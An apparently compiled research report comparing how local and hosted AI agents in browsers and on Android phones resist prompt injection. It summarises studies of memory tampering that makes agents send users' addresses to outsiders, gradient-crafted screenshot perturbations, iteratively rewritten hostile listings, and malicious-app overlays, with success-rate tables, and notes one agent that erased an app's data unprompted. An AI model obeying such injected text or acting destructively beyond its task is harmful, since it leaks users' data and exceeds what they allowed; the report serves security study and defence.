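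Keeping the browser local also avoids creating a central store of signed-in sessions that an attacker could steal. A cloud-hosted agent that remembers sign-ins keeps them on the provider's servers, where one break-in might expose many customers. Chat histories carry a similar risk. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) cites a DeepSeek database that was open to the public and contained users' chats and access keys. To steal sessions from local browsers, an attacker usually has to compromise the users' devices or software they share.

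Some designs keep part of the privacy gain by splitting the work between the device and the cloud. In *PAAC* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model on the device removes private details from text before a larger cloud model receives it. This protects only the details that the small model recognizes as private, and an agent buying a charger still needs the real address at checkout.

None of these measures controls what the agent reveals to websites. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents that read a private fact on one site would reveal it through their actions on another. In one example, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the option matching it in 90.3% of sessions, even though the user had asked them to keep it private. There was no attacker and no hostile text. Similarly, a shopping agent could read about a medical condition in the user's email and then pick products to suit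 it. The shop would learn something from the choice, even if the model ran entirely on the user's laptop.

### What the agent remembers

The agent's software has to store the record of past steps that it gives the model, along with any plan. Chat companies generally keep such records on their own servers, where outsiders can't easily alter them. An agent on the user's device may keep them in local storage instead, where a malicious browser extension could change them.

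Patlan and colleagues tested such changes on two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, using GPT-4o. They wrote directly into the agents' stored context, so the results show what tampering can do once an attacker has access, but provide little evidence of how hard it is to get that access. In one test, they added a hidden goal to each of 45 ordinary web tasks, which was to send the user's name, birth date and address to an outside website.

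The tests used two defences against ordinary injection. One marked page content as data, and the other added safety instructions to the prompt. On Agent-E, the defences made attacks from web pages much less successful, but a single change to the agent's stored plan still worked 46% of the time. Changes to Browser Use's memory worked up to 63% of the time. This is probably because the defences warn the model about text from websites, whereas the altered plan looks like the agent's own work.

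The most effective changes linked the user's task to the attacker's goal through a plausible intermediate step. In Patlan and colleagues' example, a recipe search becomes a search for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, which seems to require the user's address. Without such a link, an instruction in Browser Use's memory succeeded only 19% of the time.

When the altered plan was relevant to the task, it changed Agent-E's answers to questions of opinion 94.7% of the time and its answers to factual questions 18.7% of the time. "Which charger is best?" is at least partly a question of opinion, so a seller might be able to change the agent's recommendation without making it get any specification wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and Patlan and colleagues' early tests suggested that stronger reasoning models resist these attacks better.

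Storing an agent's files locally may not add much risk by itself, since a program that can edit them can probably do plenty of other damage. But a web page can sometimes alter an agent's memory without any access to its files. If the agent saves an injected instruction as part of its history, the instruction can return during a later task. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* describes a study of seven AI browsers in which some agents' memories mixed information from different websites. The researchers thought this probably happened when the agents revised and compressed their memories. The same could happen in a cloud-hosted agent, so moving the memory to a provider's servers would stop a malicious extension from editing it, but a hostile review could still get into it.

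### Who can notice and fix an attack

A company that runs both the browser and the model could notice the same strange form submission across thousands of accounts. With a hybrid agent, the provider sees what the model receives and returns, which may be enough to spot an injection, but it may miss what other software does on the user's computer. With a fully local agent, detection depends on the user and whatever security software they have. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) points out that this lack of oversight also helps intruders, since someone who has broken into a computer can use the browser's built-in model with no provider watching and no access key to cancel.

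Where the agent runs also affects how a fix reaches users. Brave reported the Tabstack problem on May 13, 2026, and Mozilla confirmed a fix on June 1. Because Tabstack runs in the cloud, Mozilla could presumably protect customers without asking them to install anything. Cotypist's team confirmed its problem within a day, but Brave's timeline lists no fix.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix in less than 24 hours, much faster than Mozilla, but each user remained exposed until they installed it. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Macs and Windows PCs but needs a restart to apply them, while Linux users have to run the installer again. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the memory leak affects every version before 0.17.1, so an unmaintained installation could stay vulnerable for years.

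Attackers can still reuse one attack against many devices when the software runs locally, because many people run the same few programs and models. SentinelLABS found one compressed model format on 48% of the Ollama hosts in its scans, and the same three model families were consistently the most common. It warns that a flaw in how such models process certain text could affect many machines at once.

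The number of devices hardly matters to a dishonest marketplace seller. The seller writes one listing, and every agent that opens it reads the same text, whether the agents run in one data centre or on a thousand laptops.

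## Are small local models easier to manipulate than large hosted ones?

A model's size alone is a poor guide to how easily it can be manipulated. Small models tend to notice fewer attacks than large ones, but they are also worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions. The net effect depends on how hard the attacker's goal is and how the developer trained the model.

As Brave noted, local models may be worse at recognizing attacks. But a weak model may also fail to do what the attacker wants. One agent in Wang and colleagues' simulated shop seems to have escaped some attacks by getting lost. If a review of the $40 charger told the agent to change the email address on the user's account, the agent would have to find the settings page, fill in the right field and save the change.

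### Fifteen models and one fixed attack

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. The agent acts by calling software functions, such as one that sends a payment, so it doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. The attacker's instructions are in the data these functions return, such as an email or a review. The paper mainly tests a defence that limits what an agent can do, but it also ran each model through 929 attacked episodes with no defence.

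The attacks succeeded in 16.66% of the undefended episodes. Thirteen of the 15 models had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. The table shows the three model families in which size can be compared. Task success is the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the model completed with no attack present. The last column divides attack success by task success to adjust roughly for the model's ability.

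| Model | Task success | Attack success | Attack success ÷ task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |

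In the Qwen3 family, attack success rises more than fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, but task success rises almost as much, so the ratio between them barely changes. One would expect this if all four models were about equally likely to act on injected text and the larger ones were better at carrying out its instructions.

Differences in ability can't explain the Gemma-4 results. The smallest Gemma completed more ordinary tasks than Qwen3-4B but carried out only 6 of the 929 attacks, while the 12-billion-parameter version carried out 357. The larger Gemma models seem more inclined to follow attackers' instructions. The two Qwen3.5 versions are almost equally good at ordinary tasks, but the larger one carried out 40% fewer attacks. Comparing attacks carried out with ordinary tasks completed is a crude measure, since an attacker's task may be easier or harder than the user's.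 Still, the results show that increasing a model's size can make it easier to manipulate, harder to manipulate, or neither.

Models of the same size also differ widely. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 31.9% of the time against Granite-4.2-8B. Llama probably resisted many of these attacks only because it was less capable, as it completed about a fifth of the ordinary tasks, compared with three-quarters for Granite. But a small model can be capable without being as easy to hijack as Granite. LFM2.5-2.6B completed 72.2% of the tasks and carried out 12.4% of the attacks. The much larger Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, matched Qwen3.5-4B exactly on ordinary tasks and did slightly worse against attacks.

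Attacks with easier goals succeeded more often. On eight of the models, Xu and colleagues tried an attack that asked the agent to fetch a URL containing private text, which takes one function call. It worked in 85 of 168 episodes, or about half, while the standard attacks worked 17% of the time on the same models. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model unable to complete a complicated theft could still leak an address or an order history.

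All of these figures come from attacks with fixed wording, and Xu and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A seller who kept rewriting a listing would probably succeed more often. Warning the models didn't help much, since marking the untrusted text reduced successful attacks on the eight models only from 1,258 to 1,229, out of 7,432.

### Real injections in page summaries

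The smallest models also followed injected instructions most often in another, much less demanding test. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and gave 13 models pages containing 100 of them. Each model had to summarize each page in four forms, including plain text and HTML. Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs. The rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters, and 0.6% for two closed models.

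The small models also pointed out the injection less often, in 4.8% of runs compared with 25.1% for the closed models. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still obeyed it.

Many of these injections were only meant to make the model write a different kind of text, such as random numbers or a glowing recommendation. Any working model can do that, so weak models are not protected by being unable to complete the attacker's task. This probably explains much of why the results differ from AgentDojo's, where an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed an action.

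Plain text was the most dangerous format. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in it, probably because removing the page's code also removed the signs that an instruction had been hidden from human readers. They followed fewer injections in HTML, partly because some pages were too long for them to process. Small models failed to produce a usable answer in 16.2% of all their runs, so the low rates at which they followed injections overstate their resistance.

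The "small" group contained only three models, one of them with just 0.8 billion parameters, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model counted as medium. Khodayari and colleagues also stress that they tested summaries, not complete agents. Summarizing is still fairly close to one part of the charger errand. If the user asks which charger to buy, a sentence in a listing can do harm just by changing the answer, even if the agent never operates a settings page. Small models may therefore be especially vulnerable to a seller who wants only to be recommended. The weaker models in *Magentic Marketplace* were also the ones misled by invented awards, with no injected command.

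### What the hosted models' results add

Among Anthropic's newest models, the larger one is harder to manipulate. Anthropic (2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government testing institutes. The benchmark measures an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, that chance was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, the company's current small model, and 1.0% for the more capable Opus 5.5.

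The previous small model, Haiku 4.5, scored 83.2%, so the improvement from one Haiku to the next is much larger than the remaining gap between Haiku and Opus. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, nearly three times the rate for Haiku 5.5. That figure comes from an earlier comparison by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the benchmark may have changed since. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company's small model must be easier to hijack than a rival's leading one.

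"Small" means something different for Haiku, which runs on a provider's servers, has an undisclosed number of parameters, and can't be downloaded to a laptop. Its success shows that training can make a cheaper model resistant, but not that a 4-billion-parameter model could be as resistant.

Haiku 5.5 is much easier to attack when it operates a computer through its screen, as a browsing agent does. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time on these tasks, compared with 4.0% on tasks that used software tools and 0.2% on coding tasks. Anthropic's comparison includes Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 but gives no screen-task results for them, so it doesn't show how they compare with Haiku where Haiku is most vulnerable.

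Browser tests also give mixed results. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, while The Decoder reports only 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5. In an earlier browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 12.0% for Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Adding the company's improved safeguards cut those rates to 2.4% and 1.4%, so the smaller Haiku with these safeguards was safer than Opus without them.

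With safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. The safeguards scan what the model reads and review risky actions before they happen. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets neither protection unless the agent's software includes an equivalent, so a fair comparison between local and hosted agents has to include the software around the model.

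Ranking models by figures from different tests is unreliable because the same model can get very different results. Haiku 4.5's attack success rate was 12.0% in one test and 83.2% in the other. VentureBeat reports an even wider range for Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

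No simple formula converts between success rates for one attempt and for many. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.822ⁿ, which is practically 100% after 200. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because attempts kept failing in some scenarios. Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8% and Haiku 5.5's 7.1% are not directly comparable, because the first is for one attempt with fixed wording and the second is for 15 attempts on different tasks. Qwen3-1.7B also completed fewer than a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so the similar figures don't show that it is as safe as Haiku.

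### Fara1.5, a small model built to browse

Microsoft's Fara1.5 is one of the few small models designed specifically for browsing. It comes in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, though the largest doesn't count as small here. Awadallah and colleagues report success rates of 57.3%, 63.4% and 72.3% on 300 tasks across 136 popular websites, compared with 34.1% for the older Fara-7B and 58.3% for OpenAI's hosted Operator agent. A model small enough for a good laptop can now browse about as well as a leading hosted agent from 2025.

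The improvement was greater on simulated sites for email, calendars, bookings and similar tasks, many of which would require an account in real life. Fara-7B completed 18.8% of those tasks and the 9-billion-parameter Fara1.5 completed 71.8%, although only the newer model had trained on such sites. Many of the same skills are needed to carry out an attacker's instructions. If an injected request told the agent to email someone the user's address, Fara-7B might try but fail to send the message, while Fara1.5 would be much more likely to succeed.

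To train Fara1.5, Awadallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 complete web tasks and taught the smaller models to imitate its successful attempts. About 60% of the roughly two million examples in the final mix are records of web tasks, and only 0.1%, or roughly 2,000, cover instruction following and safety together. That may be enough, since a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour. However, Awadallah and colleagues describe training the model to refuse harmful requests and to ask the user before irreversible steps, but they don't describe training it to ignore hostile instructions on a page.

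Fara1.5's developers name prompt injection as a risk that computer-use agents need protection against, and they refer users to the model card for security guidance. Their announcement gives detailed scores showing how much better Fara1.5 has become at completing browsing tasks, but it reports no injection test, so readers can't tell whether the model has also become better at refusing an attacker's instructions.

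Xu and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5 hint at how Fara1.5 might behave, because Awadallah and colleagues built Fara1.5 by training Qwen3.5 further. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 carried out 20.6% of the AgentDojo attacks and the 9-billion-parameter version 12.3%. If that difference persisted after the further training, the larger Fara1.5 would be safer as well as more capable. That is far from certain, since the training consisted mostly of completing web tasks, and Fara1.5 reads screenshots while AgentDojo supplies text.

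Fara1.5 reads only screenshots, which should protect it from instructions that never appear on the rendered page, including most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found, but not from a sentence in a charger's visible description or printed on its photograph. The model keeps only its three latest screenshots, so a hostile sentence soon drops out of view. However, it also keeps a written record of its thoughts and can store facts for later. If it has already written down "the buyer needs three chargers", that note can still mislead it after the screenshot is gone.

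### What public weights give each side

Microsoft published Fara1.5's weights in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. An attacker can run the model privately and test as many listings on it as they like, without a provider noticing the failed attempts or closing their account. *BrowseSafe++* showed how much repeated attempts can help an attacker even without access to a model's weights.

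An attacker who has the model's weights can also manipulate it more precisely, by calculating how a tiny change to each part of the input would alter the probability that the model takes the action they want. These rates of change are called gradients. The attacker changes the input in the direction that most increases the probability, then recalculates and repeats. This suits images particularly well, because a pixel can be made very slightly darker, whereas a word has to be replaced by another word.

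WebInject, a 2025 attack on agents that read screenshots, uses this method. In simplified form, it searches for a small change δ to a page's pixels x that makes this probability as high as possible:

P(a | S(x + δ), r)

Here a is the action the attacker wants, r is the user's request, and S is the process that turns the page into a screenshot. A limit on δ keeps the change hard for a person to see. Gradients can't pass through S, because a screenshot depends on how the user's device displays the page. The researchers therefore trained a separate neural network to imitate S and calculated the gradients through that.

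The finished page contains no written instructions to the agent, so a filter that searches for suspicious text would find nothing. But WebInject assumes an attacker who can alter the page itself, such as the owner of a fraudulent shop. A marketplace seller controls only the product photographs, and the attack would have to survive any resizing and compression the marketplace may apply to them. WebInject also predates Fara1.5, so it shows that agents of this kind can have the weakness but does not measure how vulnerable Fara1.5 is.

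An attack tuned to one model may fail on the next. In a separate test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. Against Haiku 4.5, it succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer tasks, but against Haiku 5.5 it succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000. The provider of a hosted model can retire the old version for everyone, but people who run Fara1.5 locally may keep the same weights for years, which gives an attacker more time and more reason to develop an attack.

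Defenders benefit from public weights too. Xu and colleagues could test 15 models without asking anyone's permission, and their experiments took about 150 hours of GPU time. Researchers can use gradients to find a model's weaknesses and train it on the attacks they discover. They can also examine the model's internal calculations to learn why it followed instructions in a product description, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model. If Microsoft won't fix a weakness in Fara1.5, someone else can retrain the model and publish a safer version. Attackers can download that version too and look for new weaknesses, and anyone still running the original remains vulnerable to the old attack.

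## How well do phone agents withstand hostile content inside apps?

Phone agents are easy to hijack with ordinary text inside apps. Android prevents sellers from using many of the tricks that work on web pages, but they can still put hostile text in a product description, which the agent has to read. In tests, such text hijacked phone agents anywhere from under 10% to more than 80% of the time. Much of that variation came from whether the agent ever reached the hostile text and whether the attacker could keep rewriting it.

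### How a phone agent sees and acts

Many phone agents, including most of those that researchers study, run on a PC and control a connected phone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. The user types a request on the PC, and the agent's software takes a screenshot of the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for app developers that lets a computer inspect and control an Android phone. The user must first turn on debugging in the phone's settings for this to work. The software draws a numbered box around each button in the screenshot and sends the picture to the model. The model returns an action, such as tapping element 3, and the software turns this into a tap at the right spot. Then it takes a new screenshot.

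Many agents also read the phone's accessibility tree. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues note in *Not an A11y* (2026) that working from the tree takes less compute and is more reliable than working from screenshots alone. However, the tree can contain text that the screen never shows.

An agent like this is usually a hybrid. Agents that come with the phone's software, such as ByteDance's Doubao or Google's Gemini on Android, can use the system's own interfaces instead of the bridge.

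### What app isolation blocks

Android runs each app in its own sandbox, so one app can't normally change another's screens or data. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rules out two common web attacks: hiding text in a page's code and adding fake elements to the page.

Jin and colleagues considered and rejected three other routes. An app can draw a floating window over another app, but only with a special permission that Android doesn't grant by default. A notification disappears quickly and has little room for text. An app that copies another's name and icon can confuse the agent only while it is choosing which app to open.

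That leaves the text that apps display on behalf of other people, such as listings, reviews and incoming messages.

There are therefore two kinds of attacker. One only publishes content, like the dishonest charger seller. The other has a malicious app on the user's phone, which gives them many more options, but they first have to get the user to install it.

### What published text can do

Liu and colleagues simulated the first kind of attacker with AgentHazard, which draws substitute text over part of an app's screen and changes the accessibility tree to match. The agent sees what it would see if a stranger had posted the text. They tested seven agents in more than 3,000 scenarios. About 500 of these came from 58 whole tasks on a simulated phone, in apps such as note-taking and music apps. The rest were single screens from 14 commercial apps.

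On the full tasks, hostile text written by people misled the agents 28.8% of the time on average. A bare command to tap something worked only 9.8% of the time. When a program combined the command with a mention of the user's task, the rate rose to 24.8%, so an attacker doesn't need much skill to mislead the agents almost as often.

How often attacks succeeded also depended heavily on the requested action. Human-written text led agents to end the task early 43.1% of the time and to tap the wrong thing 34.9%, but to leave the app only 8.5%. In one run, the user wanted to delete a single recipe, and the hostile text claimed the task was impossible. The agent decided that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data, which the hostile text had not asked it to do.

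The 28.8% average comes only from the emulator tasks, most of which did not involve shopping. The agents relied mainly on hosted models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about current agents and about models that run on the phone.

On single screens, hostile content misled the GPT-4o agent 29.2% of the time when it read only text, 42.3% when it read only screenshots and 44.2% when it read both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was misled less often but followed the same pattern. Screenshots helped both models with ordinary tasks, so a developer who adds them to improve an agent could also make it easier to mislead.

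Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, on ordinary phone tasks. Its accuracy on clean screens rose from 32.3% to 49.5%, but the rate at which hostile text misled it rose from 27.9% to 46.4%. Including attacked screens in the training brought that rate down to 33.0%, still above the original 27.9%. This was one small experiment, but it is a reason to worry about models such as Fara1.5, which was trained mostly to complete tasks.

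### Shopping apps and realistic text

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, used only single screens, but took them from ten popular apps, including Amazon and Temu. They made 1,111 attacked versions of 96 real screenshots. For each version, one model wrote text to suit the user's task, and an image-editing model added it in the app's style where an ordinary user could post. In one example, the user wants to read reviews about battery life, and one review steers the agent into adding the product to the cart.

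Attacks succeeded between 23.0% and 30.2% of the time against the five models tested. Amazon had the highest average success rate of any app, at 43%, compared with 30% for Temu and 20% for TikTok. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to the amount of user-written content on the screen, which would put marketplaces among the riskiest apps. That explanation seems plausible, but they used at most ten original screenshots from each app, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

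Attack success depended far more on the attacker's goal than on the app or the model. Text that asked the agent to wait or follow a link was among the most effective, and success rates in this top group reached 88%. Text that tried to redirect a tap within the same screen succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Requests for unusual actions, such as a long press, succeeded least often. A "please wait" message looks like a normal part of using an app, while a long press is an odd thing for a product review to mention.

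All five models ran on hosted services, although four have public weights. Among the three Qwen3-VL models, attack success fell from 28.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version to 23.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But when Xu and colleagues tested the older Qwen3 models, the larger versions carried out more attacks. The results may differ because their attacks required the agent to complete a task, while an attack on a single screen needs only one wrong action.

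Testing single screens also can't show whether an agent that adds the wrong charger to the cart would notice and remove it on the next screen. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how often the models took the same wrong action with no attack present, so some of the apparent hijackings may have been ordinary mistakes.

Realistic attack text was no more likely to succeed than text that looked out of place. The correlation between a sample's realism and the share of models it fooled was −0.03, which is close to zero. If this holds, a filter that removes odd-looking text would miss many effective attacks. But the realism scores came from a language model and matched human ratings only loosely, and the human raters hardly agreed with each other. Such noise pushes a correlation towards zero, so a modest relationship could still exist.

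### Agents that never reach the attack

A test with whole tasks can show whether an agent recovers from a wrong tap. But researchers usually put the hostile text on one page, and an agent that gets lost or takes another route may never see it. If they count those runs as safe, they will overestimate the security of incompetent agents.

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes such runs. It uses 142 tasks for 13 Android apps on emulators and places hostile instructions in emails, messages, web pages, social media posts, saved files and the output of software tools. Fifteen tasks involve a shopping app. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries it out or takes at least one concrete step towards it.

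The fourth column lists the attack success rates that Chen and colleagues report. The last column lists what those rates would have been, based on their counts, if they had kept every run.

| Model | Where it ran | Runs that reached the hostile content | Attack success in those runs | Attack success in all 142 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Hosted service | 130 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hosted service | 124 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
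| Kimi-K2.5 | Hosted service | 118 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted service | 120 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Researchers' own GPUs | 106 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Researchers' own GPUs | 89 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

Excluding runs that never reached the hostile content matters most for MAI-UI-8B, the only small model here. It failed to reach that content in 53 tasks, and counting those runs would have lowered its rate to 25.4%, making it look much safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without them, the two models are only about seven points apart. Even this comparison probably makes the small model look safer than it is, because the tasks in which it reached the attack may have been the easier ones.

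MAI-UI-8B and GUI-Owl ran on the researchers' own hardware, so this study is better evidence about local models than the previous two. But that hardware was a server with powerful graphics chips. A phone would probably need a compressed version of the model, and compression might change how well it resists attacks. Each model also attempted each task only once, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

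Chen and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3.5's instructions that content in apps is untrusted. Attack success fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but the share of runs in which the agent resisted the attack and finished the user's task barely changed. The agent mostly gave up more often, and runs in which neither the attack nor the user's task succeeded rose from two to 20. Adding a scanner for injected text and a check before each risky action lowered attack success only to 35.7%, or two fewer successful attacks. Chen and colleagues think the scanner missed many attacks because they looked like ordinary app content and contained no obvious commands.

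### Following the agent's route

Jin and colleagues moved the attack to pages the agent was likely to visit. Their system, MobileProbe, first lets the agent do the user's task with no attack and records its route. It then finds the pages on that route that show other people's content and picks the one where the agent seems closest to doing something the attacker could exploit. For the charger errand, this might be the product page just before the agent adds the charger to the cart.

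Security researchers usually choose one page in advance to carry the attack. With this fixed page, the three agents tested did not encounter the attack in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. With MobileProbe, they missed it in 3.6% to 6.0%. The 22.9% rate came from the agent using GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model designed to run on a user's device.

Counting tasks where the agent never saw the attack lowers the reported success rate. If an attack succeeds in a share s of all tasks and the agent misses it in a share m, the success rate among the tasks where the agent saw it is s / (1 − m). The small model missed 22.9% of the attacks, so if a fixed-page test reported a 30% success rate for it, the rate among the attacks it saw would be 0.30 / 0.771, or about 39%.

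That is a worthwhile correction, but rewriting the text made a much larger difference. MobileProbe can try up to 15 attacks on each task. After each failure, a language model looks at what the agent did and revises the wording. Jin and colleagues compared this with ready-made text from earlier benchmarks, including Liu and colleagues', placed on the same pages. These are the success rates for published text alone:

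| Agent's model | Ready-made text | Text that MobileProbe revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 10.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with a small model to locate buttons | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.9% | 78.8% |

The small model was about four times as vulnerable as Gemini to the ready-made text, but the persistent attacker did equally well against both. A large hosted model may therefore protect a user from careless attackers but do little against a determined one. *BrowseSafe++* found a similar pattern in browser agents.

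An attack would be harder for a real seller than for MobileProbe, Jin and colleagues' system, which had access to the user's exact task and the agent's reasoning. A seller can't watch a shopper's phone. But someone selling chargers can easily guess that the user wants to buy one, and can practise on their own copy of the agent. The figures of around 80% are best read as what an attacker can achieve with good information and some patience, not as a prediction of how often shoppers will meet such an attack.

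The user might not notice a successful attack, because the agent may still finish the task it was given. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happened when attacks stole information or made an unauthorized change, counting only tasks that the agent could normally complete. The two Gemini agents still finished the user's task about two-thirds of the time, and GUI-Owl did so 46.4% of the time. For example, an agent could buy the right charger at the right price after sending the user's address to a stranger. A more capable agent would presumably make an attack harder to notice, because it is better at completing both the user's task and the attacker's.

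Attacks succeeded somewhat less often in tasks that used a single app (75.9% to 82.4%) than in tasks that crossed between apps (89.4% to 92.2%). Buying a laptop charger in one marketplace app is closer to the first group, but it belongs in the second if the agent must also find the laptop's model number in an old email. These figures include attacks that used fake dialogs as well as published text.

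Agents also seem easier to hijack on tasks they struggle with. MobileProbe's success rate against Gemini was 90.3% on tasks that Gemini failed even without an attack, compared with 85.1% overall. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 would have failed most of its hijacked tasks anyway. They suggest that hostile text gives a stuck agent a clear and easy next step.

Jin and colleagues tested whole tasks in 12 apps and ran each task three times. Gemini ran on Google's servers. GUI-Owl is small enough to run locally, but the study used emulated phones, so it doesn't show how a fully local agent would behave on a real phone.

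### Nine routes into the accessibility tree

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials of whole tasks on real Samsung phones controlled from a PC. They tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which both rely mainly on the accessibility tree. Each framework used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (35 billion). Both models are too large to count as small in this report, and the researchers don't state where the models ran, so the results can't show what would happen with a model on the phone itself.

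The user's task was always harmless, such as summarizing a web page or a grocery list. In eight of the nine attacks, the hostile text told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the software's build number and include it in its answer. This request was a safe substitute for a more harmful one. These attacks show that strangers' text can send the agent into an unrelated app, but not that an attacker could collect what the agent finds there.

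Overall success ranged from 15.0% for Mobile-Use with Qwen to 82.2% for MobileRun with Gemma. These averages mix attacks that any stranger could attempt with attacks that need access to the phone. Deivasigamani and colleagues don't sort the routes this way, so the second column below is an inference from how each route works.

| Where the hostile text was | What the attacker would probably need | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
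|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Only published content | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | An invitation that reaches the user's calendar | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Notification | A message that triggers one, or an app on the phone | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Contact's notes field | A contact card that the user saves, or access to contacts | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grocery list in a notes app | Text that the user saves, or access to the notes | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
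| Invisible text in an app | Control of that app | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Overlay in the browser | A way to draw over the browser | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | A way to draw over other apps | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| The agent's saved guide to an app | Access to the agent's files | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The web page is the only attack route that clearly requires nothing more than publishing content, and it is also the most similar to a product listing. It was the most effective route against Mobile-Use with Qwen, the safest of the four combinations, and hijacked it in four of five trials. That agent's average hijack rate was only 15.0% because it completely resisted six of the eight routes. A shopper who chose it for its low average would be relying on protection against attacks that a seller can't easily carry out.

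The samples are small, with five trials for each Mobile-Use figure and 20 for most MobileRun figures. The researchers also warn that leftovers from one trial, such as an open settings page, may have made the next attack easier. But the high rates for the web page are hard to explain that way, since they appear with both frameworks and both models.

Counting only completed attacks also leaves out some unwanted behaviour. Mobile-Use with Qwen took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 27.5% of trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the attack. Some first steps, such as opening the settings app, are harmless, but others, such as sending a message, do harm even if the agent then stops.

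Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as the accessibility tree reduced attack success in three of four comparisons, in one case from 89% to 62%, and slightly increased it in the fourth. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding screenshots made agents easier to mislead. Developers can't rely on either effect, and a screenshot offers no protection when the hostile text is visible on screen.

### A malicious app on the same phone

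An attacker who controls an app can do more than publish text, even if Android isolates that app from the others. Jin and colleagues tested a fairly modest version of this, where the user installs an altered copy of a popular app, perhaps because it promised to remove ads. The altered app shows a fake dialog inside its own window. The dialog attack succeeded 88.9% to 95.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% to 81.8% for published text. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a dialog attack counted as successful as soon as the agent pressed "Accept".

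Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker whose app runs in the background while the agent works elsewhere on the phone. They used two real phones to test five open-source agent frameworks, all of which used the debugging bridge. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of their seven attacks.

Some attacks exploit the difference between what a person sees and what a screenshot contains. The malicious app can put text on the screen that the user won't notice but the model can read, or cover a real app with an imitation. Other attacks target the connection between the phone and the PC. Because Android has no dedicated channel for agents, these frameworks use tools built for debugging or accessibility, and another app may be able to read or alter the data that passes through them. In the worst case, the attacker could run commands on the user's PC, which the phone's sandbox does not protect.

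The researchers ran each attack 20 times per framework, and most succeeded nearly every time. However, an attack often counted as successful if the step it targeted worked, such as getting the model to read concealed text, whether or not the agent abandoned its whole task to follow the attacker's instructions. These results therefore aren't comparable with the attack success rates above.

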